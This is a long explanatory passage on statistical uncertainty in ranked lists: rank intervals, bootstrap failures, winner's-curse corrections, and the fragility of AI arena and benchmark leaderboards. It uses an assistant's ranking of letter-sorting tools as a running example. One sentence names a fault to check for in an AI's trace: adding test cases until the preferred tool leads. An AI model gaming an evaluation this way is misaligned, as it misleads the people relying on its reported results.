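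Tone had a smaller effect. The researchers added hedges such as "perhaps" to the reasoning, left it neutral, or added confident phrases such as "without doubt". The share of participants who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include both sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the fall may come from fewer false alarms. Still, confident wording in a trace has little benefit if its main effect is to discourage readers from objecting.

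Telling reviewers what to look for may help. Park and colleagues also gave the flawed reasoning to AI models and asked them to find the error. The models caught 31% of missing steps when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt described the possible kinds of error, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. The researchers did not test this change on people, and the experiment concerned moral verdicts, on which readers have strong opinions of their own. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that users told to look for the number of test cases will do better than users told to review the trace carefully.

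### The effect of coming first

Palod and colleagues tested single answers, as did Park and colleagues. The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study compared several answers but ranked them themselves. None of these experiments gave people a list that a system had already ranked, so they can't show what a first-place ranking adds to a trace's effect on users' judgement. In the research on position, participants saw ranked lists but no record of how the system had produced them.

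The best-known experiments concern search results. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson report five randomised, double-blind experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Each of the first three involved 102 people from San Diego, who read short biographies of the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election and stated a preference, according to an account in Communications of the ACM. They then used search results whose order might favour one candidate. The fourth experiment repeated the third online across the United States, and the fifth took place in India during a real election, according to AcaWiki's page on the paper. Biased rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

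Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the result in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, as part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Preferences shifted by 39.0% on their measure, and they attribute the effect largely to the order of the results. The same two researchers led the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

These shifts would probably be smaller in the letter test. A search page affects which articles people read, and the articles change their minds, whereas the office can see all six tools and their scores at once. An election also has no correct answer, so a changed preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

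Fingerprint examiners are a closer comparison because they must examine every candidate and some of their conclusions are definitely wrong. When police find a mark at a crime scene, software can search a database of known prints and return the most similar ones, ranked by score. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the order of these lists affects examiners' conclusions.

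They used 160 marks of medium or low quality and built candidate lists for them, half with 10 prints and half with 20. For each mark they prepared five versions of the list:

- In one version, the matching print came first.
- In another, it was second in the short lists or third in the long ones.
- A lower placing put it eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20.
- In another version, it came last.
- The remaining version did not contain the matching print, and most examiners received this one, since real searches usually fail to find a match.

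The researchers also changed the scores in some lists, either alone or together with the order. Twenty-three qualified examiners worked through the lists as part of their normal duties, without knowing they were in a study. They had to decide whether each print matched, did not match or was inconclusive. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, the print they chose was more likely to come from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Changing the scores of the matching prints had no such effect.

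This is strong evidence that position influences even experts who can inspect the underlying evidence. The design also rules out the objection that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Dror and Wertheim deliberately chose marks that were hard to judge, so the result doesn't show that examiners are careless with clear prints. Dror and Wertheim also point out that when the evidence is clear enough, a bias can affect how someone weighs it without changing their conclusion. Position should therefore matter most in close cases, such as the choice between tools A and B.

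Printing scores beside the names may not be enough to keep list order from influencing users. The letter list already shows 84.0% and 82.5%, and a user could see that the difference is small. But the fingerprint examiners had scores too, and their errors followed the order instead. A similarity score from a matching algorithm is harder to interpret than a percentage of letters sorted correctly, so the office might pay more attention to its scores than the examiners did to theirs.

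Dror and Wertheim cite earlier research in which people leaned towards the first option in a list even when the order was random, so the habit doesn't depend on a good ranking. When a fingerprint system often places the true match first, examiners also have a good reason to expect it there. Dror and Wertheim also discuss the Madrid bombing case, in which examiners attributed a print to the wrong person. The two prints were remarkably similar, and the software could find such a close resemblance only because it had searched tens of millions of prints.

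In the letter test, tool A costs twice as much as tool B. An office that buys whichever tool is ranked first will choose A after the first 200 letters and B after the next 200, although neither tool has changed.

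## Working out how certain the order is

After the first test, the office could have worked out that a second test might well put B ahead of A. The execution log has all the data needed for this, because it shows which of the 200 letters each tool sorted correctly. The office would first calculate the uncertainty of a single score, then that of the gap between two scores, and finally that of the ranks.

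### The uncertainty of one score

A tool sorts each letter either correctly or incorrectly, so its score is a proportion. The standard error of a proportion measures how much the score would typically vary from one test of the same size to another:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of letters. For tool A, the standard error is the square root of 0.84 × 0.16 / 200, or about 2.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because about 95% of normally distributed errors fall within that distance.

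| Tool | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.6 | 78.9 to 89.1 |
| B | 82.5% | 2.7 | 77.2 to 87.8 |
| C | 82.0% | 2.7 | 76.7 to 87.3 |
| D | 80.5% | 2.8 | 75.0 to 86.0 |
| E | 76.0% | 3.0 | 70.1 to 81.9 |
| F | 70.0% | 3.2 | 63.6 to 76.4 |

Because $n$ is under a square root, the office would need four times as many letters to halve these errors.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

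The intervals for A and F in this table don't overlap, so A looks clearly better than F. The intervals for A and E share the range from 78.9 to 81.9, but that overlap isn't enough to conclude that the test can't separate those two, although many readers would check for overlaps and might draw that conclusion.

The gap between A and E would have to exceed 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, or 11.0 points, for the two intervals not to overlap. This is too strict because it allows for A being very lucky and E very unlucky at once, which rarely happens. If the assistant had tested the tools on separate sets of letters, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 4.0 points. A gap of 7.8 points would then be enough.

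The assistant actually used the same letters for every tool, which helps further. A smudged letter tends to defeat both tools and a clear one tends to suit both, so much of the luck cancels out when the office subtracts one score from the other. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a software package for measuring the uncertainty of ranks, and their formula for the gap includes this effect as a covariance, a measure of how far two scores rise and fall together:

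$$SE_{\text{gap}}^2 = SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}_{12}$$

With right-or-wrong answers, the formula reduces to a count of the letters on which the two tools differ. If the first tool alone is right on $b$ letters and the second alone on $c$, the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Tools A and B were both right on 156 letters and both wrong on 23. A alone was right on 12, and B alone on 9. A therefore leads by 3 letters in 200, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from B being about 3.0 points better to A being about 6.0 points better, so the test is compatible with either tool being ahead.

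The office can check this without a formula. If A and B were equally good, each of the 21 letters that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would then happen about two times in three.

A was right and E wrong on 25 letters, while E was right and A wrong on 9. The gap is 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 13.6, so A is very probably better than E even though their separate intervals overlap. A difference is usually real when the separate intervals don't overlap, but when they do, the reader still has to check the interval for the gap.

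### From gaps to a rank interval

The office compares A with each of the other five tools to find the positions A could hold. Each 95% interval carries a 5% risk of a false claim, so the overall risk across the five could reach 25%. The simplest remedy is to divide a 5% overall risk equally among the comparisons. Each interval then has 99% confidence and extends 2.58 standard errors on either side of the gap.

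| A compared with | A alone right | Other tool alone right | Gap (points) | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 9 | 1.5 | −4.4 to 7.4 |
| C | 13 | 9 | 2.0 | −4.0 to 8.0 |
| D | 16 | 9 | 3.5 | −2.9 to 9.9 |
| E | 25 | 9 | 8.0 | 0.6 to 15.4 |
| F | 38 | 10 | 14.0 | 5.4 to 22.6 |

Only the intervals for E and F lie entirely above zero, so only those two tools are clearly worse than A. A tool's best possible rank is one more than the number of tools clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of tools minus the number clearly worse. No tool is clearly better than A and two are clearly worse, so A's rank interval is 1 to 4.

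The leading group is therefore A, B, C and D. With only 200 letters, we can't tell whether the four are equally good, and D could be almost ten points worse than A.

### How many letters would settle it?

A larger test would narrow the intervals. To find the size at which a gap of $d$ would just exclude zero, the office can turn the paired formula around. If $q$ is the share of letters that only one of the two tools gets right, then

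$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

For A and B, $q$ is 21/200, or 0.105, and $d$ is 0.015, so the assistant would need about 1,800 letters, nine times as many as in the original test. If the assistant had given each tool a separate set of letters, it would have needed about 4,800 for each.

Even 1,800 letters might not be enough. If the true gap is 1.5 points, or three letters in every 200, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the office would need someone to label about 3,700 letters.

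### What counts as one case?

These formulas treat every letter as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 letters came from only 40 senders, five from each. A tool that misreads one sender's layout would probably fail on all five, so the test would provide less information than one with 200 unrelated letters. The office could average the results for each sender and calculate the error from those 40 averages.

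The choice of what to count as one case can greatly change how certain a ranking appears. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on the MMLU benchmark, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of each question. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate case, but when they treated each subject as one case, the rank intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average gap between any two models was the same in both analyses, and only the estimate of its uncertainty changed.

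Both analyses are valid, but they support different claims. The first describes these particular questions, while the second allows for other subjects that might have given different results. A disclosure that reports a rank interval should therefore also state what the system counted as one case.

### One option or the whole list

A rank interval's guarantee can cover either a single option that the user had in mind beforehand or every rank in the list at once. Chetverikov and colleagues illustrate both with the mathematics scores of 37 countries in PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. Each country tests only a sample of its students, so its score has a sampling error.

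The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a 95% rank interval of 7 to 23, so we can't tell from the data whether it belongs near the top of the table or in the lower half. Someone interested only in the United Kingdom needs only its comparisons with the 36 other countries.

Someone who wants to read the whole table needs intervals that are all correct together, which involves comparing 666 pairs of countries. Chetverikov and colleagues simulate thousands of sets of random errors and record the largest standardised error in each set. They then replace 1.96 with the value that 95% of these maximums stay below, instead of splitting the 5% risk equally among the comparisons. Germany's interval for the whole table is 7th to 24th place. Intervals at the bottom are much narrower because the scores there are further apart, and Colombia's contains only last place.

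The same method shows which countries could be among the true top five. The published top five were Japan, Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland, but the 95% set contains 12 countries. Poland was only 0.3 points ahead of Switzerland, and the standard errors of their scores were 2.6 and 2.9 points.

In the letter test, A's rank interval of 1 to 4 is designed to cover a single option. Strictly, its guarantee applies only if the office had decided to ask about A before seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the guarantee doesn't hold for an option that someone picks because of its rank, and this office is interested in A because A came first. To cover the whole list, the office would have to compare 15 pairs of tools. If it splits the 5% risk equally among them, the interval for A against E runs from −0.4 to 16.4, and A's rank interval widens to 1 to 5.

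More efficient methods may narrow this a little, but E's exclusion from the leading group is clearly fragile. That matters less to the office because it is choosing between A and B, which no version of the calculation separates. A designer who can't predict which option users will look at should use the whole-list guarantee.

The drawback is wider intervals. Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle*, note that the intervals for published rankings of universities and medical institutions are often too wide to support firm conclusions about their ranks. They offer a method that can give narrower intervals when the true scores are close. In their simulations, neither this method nor a standard test of all the pairs was always better. Wide intervals can be frustrating, but a narrow interval would be misleading if the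 data are weak.

### Ties and the bootstrap

Programmers often use a shortcut called the bootstrap. The software draws 200 letters at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and ranks the tools on the new set. After thousands of repetitions, it reports the range that contains 95% of each tool's ranks. The method is easy to program, and it accounts for the tools having sorted the same letters.

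Resampling can fail badly when two options are equally good. If A and B have the same true score, either could be ranked first or second, so a valid interval for each must include both ranks. But every new set is drawn from the original 200 letters. If A happened to score higher on those letters, it will also lead in most of the new sets, and its interval may leave out second place.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, measured the failure using simulated data with known true ranks. Bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when there were no ties, but 66% of the time when there were. Intervals built by comparing pairs, as in the letter test, contained them 98% of the time with ties and almost always without ties.

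*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* traces the problem to the fact that ranks move in whole steps. A tiny change in a score can move an option up a place, so the theory that justifies the bootstrap for averages doesn't apply to ranks. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with starting assumptions about the scores, have a related weakness. They usually assume that the true scores could lie anywhere on a continuous scale, and Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that this gives exact ties a probability of zero.

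Exact ties may be rare among real options, but near-ties cause similar problems, and users most need a reliable interval when options are nearly tied.

### Rank probabilities

A rank interval shows which positions are possible but not how likely each one is. A rank probability estimates the chance that an option would take a given position if someone repeated the comparison on new cases.

For A and B alone, the office can work this out from the paired counts. If the true gap were exactly 1.5 points, B would beat A in about 22% of new tests with 200 letters, and the two would tie in about 7%. Allowing for the chance that the true gap is smaller or larger than 1.5 points raises B's chance of winning a repeat to about 29%. Even that may be too low, because the luck that helped put A first probably inflated its score. A's chance of coming first among all six tools is lower than its chance of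 beating B, since C or D could also overtake it.

The hiring experiment in *Humble AI in the real-world* calculated rank probabilities for a much longer list. Its researchers worked with a widely used recruitment platform, real job descriptions and anonymised candidate profiles. They could feed profiles into the scoring system and read the scores, but they treated its inner workings as unknown. Their method had four steps:

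1. For each candidate, they hid randomly chosen features of the profile and had the system score what was left. They did this many times, which gave each candidate a range of scores.
2. They drew one score at random from each candidate's range and ranked everyone by these scores.
3. They repeated the draw many times. The share of draws in which a candidate came third, for example, was that candidate's probability of being third.
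4. They averaged each candidate's ranks over all the draws and sorted the candidates by this average.

The researchers assumed that each job had 1,000 candidates and that a recruiter would look at 50 of them. They then compared the system's ordinary ranking with the new one for 16 jobs. The number of candidates that the two shortlists of 50 shared can be calculated from the published similarity scores. It was 41 for a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, 24 for an office administrator, one for a sales executive and zero for a business development manager. The median was 13. Two shortlists picked at random would share two or three.

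### What masking measures

These results seem to show that the ordinary shortlist is nearly arbitrary for some jobs, and the researchers see them as support for caution in using such systems. But hiding features measures sensitivity, which is how much a score changes when part of the profile is missing. Sensitivity can be a poor guide to how often the system is wrong about who suits the job, which a recruiter would want to know.

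If a system scored candidates by postcode and the masking never hid the postcode, the scores would never change, so the method would rate a useless ranking as completely certain. A good system that relies on a required nursing licence would look uncertain, because its scores would fall sharply whenever the masking hid the licence.

Masking may also lower strong candidates' scores more than weak candidates' scores, because strong candidates have more relevant experience to hide. Part of the difference between the old and new rankings would then come from the method penalising good profiles, not from uncertainty in the old ranking. This could help explain why two shortlists had nobody in common. Random errors that were as likely to raise a score as to lower it would normally leave many of the same people near the top.

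The researchers tested rank averaging on artificial data. They added random noise to the scores behind a known ranking and found that average ranks recovered the true order better than a single noisy ranking did. This supports averaging only for the kind of noise they added, and it doesn't show that hiding features produces the right amount of noise. They acknowledge that validation is difficult in hiring because nobody knows the true outcome of a screening decision.

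Rank probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated. The letter office can check calibration by testing the tools again, but a recruiter mostly can't, because the employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. Until recruiters can check calibration, a hiring system should describe these figures as a measure of how much its ranking depends on the details of each profile.

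### Removing a few votes

Another way to test a ranking is to look for the smallest change in the data that would alter it. Researchers have done this with model arenas, websites where people compare the answers of two AI models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

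$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They removed the votes that did most to support the existing order, then recalculated all the scores to confirm the effect. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to move the second-placed model into first place. Both models were versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the second-placed model had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

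In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader in a set of the same size by removing five votes or reversing three. The two results don't conflict, because each search finds a group of votes that changes the leader, but not necessarily the smallest one. In most of the arenas in both studies, removing fewer than 1% of the votes changed the leader.

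MT-bench was the exception among the arenas that Huang and colleagues tested. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges made it more stable. It also compares only six models, so the leading scores may have been further apart.

These numbers come from deliberately removing the most damaging votes. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset, the Chatbot Arena leader stayed the same in 77 trials, and the leaders in the other eight datasets never changed. Random removal is closer to sampling error. Targeted removal shows how few votes a lead depends on, but it doesn't give the probability that the order is wrong.

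Intervals reduce the problem but don't remove it. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on intervals, in which a model drops a place only for each rival whose whole interval lies above its own. With these ranks, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change the group in first place, which is still only 0.05% of the total. However, they counted another model joining the group as a change, and this is a smaller change than a model losing the lead.

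Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, in which the lower of two neighbouring models in each ranking had to move so far ahead that their intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as simply swapping the two. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. In the smallest dataset, of 278 tennis matches, they couldn't produce such a reversal even by removing 5% of the data.

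The letter test behaves in much the same way. If the assistant removed four of the 12 letters that A got right and B got wrong, B would lead by 165 to 164. Removing two of the 25 that A got right and E got wrong would bring E into the leading group at the 99% level. Any rule with a cut-off will have borderline cases like E, so a change in the group's membership shouldn't cause much alarm. The result about first place is more useful to the office, because most people can understand "Four letters out of 200 decide who comes first", and the assistant could print that beside the list.

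### When the leader is good enough

The calculations so far have been about whether A is the best tool, but the office may not need to know that. If two tools are almost equally good, finding the better one would take thousands of letters, and choosing the worse one would make very little difference.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU analysis, the test that treated every question and wording as a separate case distinguished between models whose scores were nearly the same. To deal with this, they set a margin below which a difference doesn't matter. When they required a difference of more than two percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped.

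*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when to stop collecting data. The system it describes helps a person choose among several options by asking which of two they prefer and by how much. With 15 options there are 105 possible questions, and most people would tire of answering them all. After each answer, the system estimates the value of every option and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the option currently ranked first is worse than the best one by more than a chosen tolerance. It stops asking questions when this limit is low enough.

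The system calculates the limit by adding up each rival's probability of beating the leader by more than the tolerance. A simplified version works for the letter test if the office treats the error in each gap as normally distributed and assumes nothing about the tools beforehand.

| Shortfall the office would accept | Upper limit on the chance that A falls short by more |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
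| 1 point | 27% |
| 2 points | 12% |
| 3 points | 5% |

An office that would accept a loss of three points, or six letters in every 200, already has enough data to choose A, but one that insists on the best tool needs more data.

In simulations, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek set a tolerance of 5% of the best option's value and allowed a 10% risk of exceeding it. The rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional questions. When the system stopped because it had met the limit, the loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of runs, which is within the 10% allowed. However, the limit depends on assumptions about how noisy people's answers are, so the system could stop too early if real users are less consistent than assumed.

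The rule also differs from adding letters until A is ahead, which is a fault to look for in a trace. The tolerance and the accepted risk are fixed in advance, and the limit accounts for the data's uncertainty. The rule's guarantee is a probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so it holds however the system chose its questions. Ordinary 95% intervals lose their guarantee if someone checks them after every few letters and stops when the result suits them.

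A similar rule uses the expected loss, which weights each possible shortfall by its probability. For tool A, the expected loss compared with the best of the six is at most 0.7 points, or between one and two letters in every 200. If the office can tolerate that, it has no reason to test further before choosing A. For tool B, the expected loss compared with the better of A and B is about 1.9 points, or nearly four letters in every 200. The office can weigh that loss against paying half the price.

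## Correcting the score of the top-ranked option

If the office buys tool A, it will want to know what share of letters A will sort correctly. The list gives A a score of 84.0%, but A will probably do slightly worse, because it came first partly through luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. When an option is picked for having the highest score, that score tends to overstate its true performance.

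Suppose two tools would each sort 80% of all letters correctly. On any one test, each tool's score is about as likely to be above 80% as below it. The higher score is below 80% only when both are, which happens about one time in four if the scores vary independently. With four such tools, all four scores are below 80% about one time in 16. The highest score is therefore usually too high, even though each tool's score is right on average. The bias comes from testing several tools and then taking the highest score as the estimate. If the office had settled on A before the test, 84.0% would be a fair estimate.

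### How much to subtract from A's score

The office can estimate the inflation by assuming that the four tools in the leading group are equally good and that the errors in their scores are roughly normally distributed. Luck that all four tools share, such as an easy batch of letters, doesn't affect which one ranks first, so only each tool's individual luck matters.

A gap between two scores contains two portions of individual luck, so its standard error is √2 times that of one portion. For A and B, the gap's standard error was 2.3 points. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected inflation is

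$$1.03 \times \frac{2.3}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

This reduces A's score from 84.0% to about 82.3%. As a check, if the four tools are equally good, the best estimate of their common score is the average of the four, which is also about 82.3%.

The inflation grows with the number of tools compared. With ten equally good tools it would be about 2.5 points, and with a hundred about 4.1. Tools that the assistant tested but left out of the list also count, which is another reason to look for them in the trace. Halving the inflation, like halving the standard error, takes four times as many letters.

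Equal ability is the more doubtful assumption. If A is truly better than the others, it needed less luck to win, and 1.7 points is too much to subtract. The normal approximation is reasonable for scores around 80% on 200 letters, but poor for a test of 20 letters or for scores close to 100%.

Anyone who corrects A's score should correct the others as well. Comparing A's corrected 82.3% with B's original 82.5% would make B look better, but B's second place is also partly due to luck. Under the same assumptions, B's original score is about half a point too high and D's is 1.7 points too low. The corrected scores of all four tools lie between 82.0% and 82.5%, and the remaining differences are not meaningful.

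### An inflated score and a wrong choice

An office can misestimate A's score and still be right to choose A. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate two quantities that people often confuse. The bias of the chosen option's score is the reported score minus that option's true score. The loss from the choice, often called regret, is the true score of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

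Suppose A would sort 82% of future letters correctly and B would sort 83%. The reported 84% overstates A's performance by two percentage points, and an office that chooses A will have one percentage point fewer letters sorted correctly than if it had chosen B. Correcting the 84% would give the office a better forecast of A's performance but would not close the gap with B.

Both quantities depend on the true gap between the options. For two tools with a true gap of $d$, if $s$ is the standard error of the measured gap, the averages over many tests are

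$$\text{inflation} = s\,\phi(d/s), \qquad \text{loss} = d\,\Phi(-d/s)$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. With $s$ at 2.3 points, as for A and B, the formulas give:

| True gap (points) | Average inflation of the winning score (points) | Average loss from the choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
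| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |

The inflation is greatest when the tools are equally good, which is also when it doesn't matter which one is chosen. An office that only wants the best tool can therefore ignore the inflation and pick the highest score. It needs the corrected score when it compares the winner with something outside the test. If the clerks who now sort the post get 83% right, correcting A's score from 84.0% to 82.3% turns a reason to switch into a reason not to.

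### Five remedies

The subtraction above relies on the four tools being equal. Other corrections make different assumptions:

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | Cases that played no part in the choice | An unbiased score for the winner, with an ordinary interval | The fresh cases are of the same kind as future ones |
| Shrinkage | Every score and its standard error | A corrected score for every option | The true scores belong to one common distribution |
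| Conditional inference | The scores, their standard errors and covariances, and the rule for picking the winner | A corrected score and an interval for this particular winner | Roughly normal errors |
| Zoom correction | The scores and a limit on the likely error of each | An interval for the winner, but no corrected score | The error limits are right |
| Resampling fewer cases | Every option's result on every case | An adjustment for each position in the list | The cases are independent of one another |

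Testing the chosen option on new cases is the easiest remedy to explain. The office picks A using all 200 letters, then has someone label another 200 and tests A on those. The new score has no winner's curse because the new letters did not influence the choice.

If nobody can label more letters, the assistant could choose a winner on 100 of the existing ones and score it on the other 100, but this makes a wrong choice more likely. If the true gap between A and B is 1.5 points, the chance of choosing the worse one rises from about 26% to 32%. The 95% interval for the winner's score also widens, from about five points on either side to about seven. Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the letters by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, but the halves may choose different tools, in which case the average isn't an estimate of either tool's score.

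Shrinkage moves every score towards the average of all the options. Berman and colleagues describe a version in which each option keeps a share $\alpha$ of its distance from that average:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{variance of the true scores}}{\text{variance of the true scores} + \text{squared standard error}}$$

The software estimates the variance of the true scores by subtracting the variance expected from sampling error from the variance of the observed scores. Across all six tools, the average score is 79.2%, and the correction keeps about 74% of A's distance from that average, which gives A a score of 82.8%. If the assistant includes only A to D, their scores differ by no more than sampling error would produce, so the correction removes all of A's distance from the group's average and A's score drops to 82.3%. The corrected score therefore depends partly on which options the designer includes.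 With only a few options, the estimated variance is also unreliable, and shrinkage will understate the score of an option that really is far better than the rest.

Conditional inference takes A's win as given. Based on B's result and how the two scores vary together, A could have come first only by scoring above roughly 80%. The method therefore treats A's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below that point, and finds the true scores that could plausibly have produced the observed 84.0%. The estimate is about 83.8%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 89%.

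These results are very sensitive to close rivals. If B had sorted two more letters correctly and finished one letter behind A, the estimate for A would fall to about 81.3% and the interval would run from about 65% to 89%. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof that the average length of such intervals is infinite. A hybrid method by Andrews and colleagues limits the length by combining the conditional interval with one that covers every option at once. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid method was more stable than resampling, but its intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

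Zrnic and Fithian's own remedy, the zoom correction, corrects only for options that had a realistic chance of winning. A simple version starts with an interval wide enough to allow for all the options. If the last-placed option trails by more than four times the interval's half-width, the software drops it, reduces the permitted error slightly from 5%, and recalculates with the remaining options. This sets the lower end of the interval. A similar procedure sets the upper end, which is never further from the score than the lower end, because the winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low. When the winner is far ahead of the other options, the result approaches the ordinary interval.

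The method does not help in the letter test. The simple version needs one error limit that covers every tool, so it must use F's standard error of 3.2 points, the largest of the six. A tool would then need to trail by about 34 points to drop out, and F trails by only 14. The resulting interval for A is about 75% to 93%, which is wider than the 77% to 91% given by a plain correction for six comparisons using A's own standard error. Zrnic and Fithian also give a version for options with unequal errors.

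The zoom correction guarantees that, over many tests, at least 95% of the intervals contain the winner's true score. Because this is an average across all winners, the rate can be much lower in the tests that one particular option wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which zoom intervals met the average guarantee but fell short for particular winners. The average guarantee may be enough for a company that publishes thousands of ranked lists. But the office is about to buy A because A won, so it needs a guarantee that holds in the tests A wins.

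Bakshi and colleagues meet the stricter guarantee by having the software pick the winner in a lottery that strongly favours high scores. Because the exact odds are known, the software can correct for the selection without working out which scores would have led to the same winner. In their example, the lottery did almost as well as taking the top score, and standard conditional intervals were nearly six times as long as theirs. With a fairly strict limit on the randomness, the letter test's lottery would choose A more than 99% of the time. But the user must accept the result of the draw, because an office that overruled results it disliked would lose the guarantee.

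No method did best throughout Berman and colleagues' simulations, most of which compared two options. When the options were nearly equal, cross-fitting left the least bias in the winner's score. When one was clearly better, the uncorrected score did best. They recommend using all the data, without correction, to choose the option. A and B are close to a tie, so the office needs a correction for the winner's score. The simple subtraction and the two versions of shrinkage put A's score between 82.3% and 82.8%. That difference is small compared with an interval more than ten points wide, and testing A on fresh letters would be a better use of the office's time than choosing between the formulas.

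### An audit of 14 leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied the remaining remedy, resampling fewer cases, to 14 public benchmarks for AI models. Their software draws $m$ tasks at random from the $N$ in a benchmark, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on that draw. It then compares the score of the model in each position with the same model's score on the full benchmark. After $B$ draws, the adjustment for position $k$ is

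$$\hat{b}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(s^{*}_{i,k} - s_{i,k}\right)$$

where $s^{*}_{i,k}$ is the score, in draw $i$, of the model that came $k$th in that draw, and $s_{i,k}$ is the same model's score on the full benchmark.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary bootstrap, which uses full-sized draws, is unreliable for near-ties. In a smaller draw, random variation is larger relative to the leader's advantage, so close rivals come first more often. Smaller draws also exaggerate the inflation, and the factor $\sqrt{m/N}$ scales it back. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, which is 117 for the 200 letters. For A and B alone, this would give an adjustment of about 0.8 points.

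The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from public code repositories. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 systems shared the lead with 79.2%. The adjustment lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. First place was uncertain, since the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third-placed system in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group. Their rule requires the rank intervals of all members to share at least one position, in this case sixth place. They use 80% intervals, which is a lenient standard. With 95% intervals the group has 24 members, and with 99% intervals it has 29.

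The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system should have to beat the previous record by more than the estimated inflation to claim the lead. This is a useful rule of thumb but not an exact test, because the previous record was inflated too and the 0.9 estimate comes from the 2026 list. The rank intervals are a better guide to whether one system has overtaken another.

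The other benchmarks in the audit cover customer service, following instructions and the quality of written answers. These seven show the range of results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
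| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The adjustment was more than one point in seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one model in the leading group. The largest adjustments were on the two tests with only 50 tasks, but the size of the lead also matters. The telecom test has only 114 tasks, yet its leader was far enough ahead to need almost no correction.

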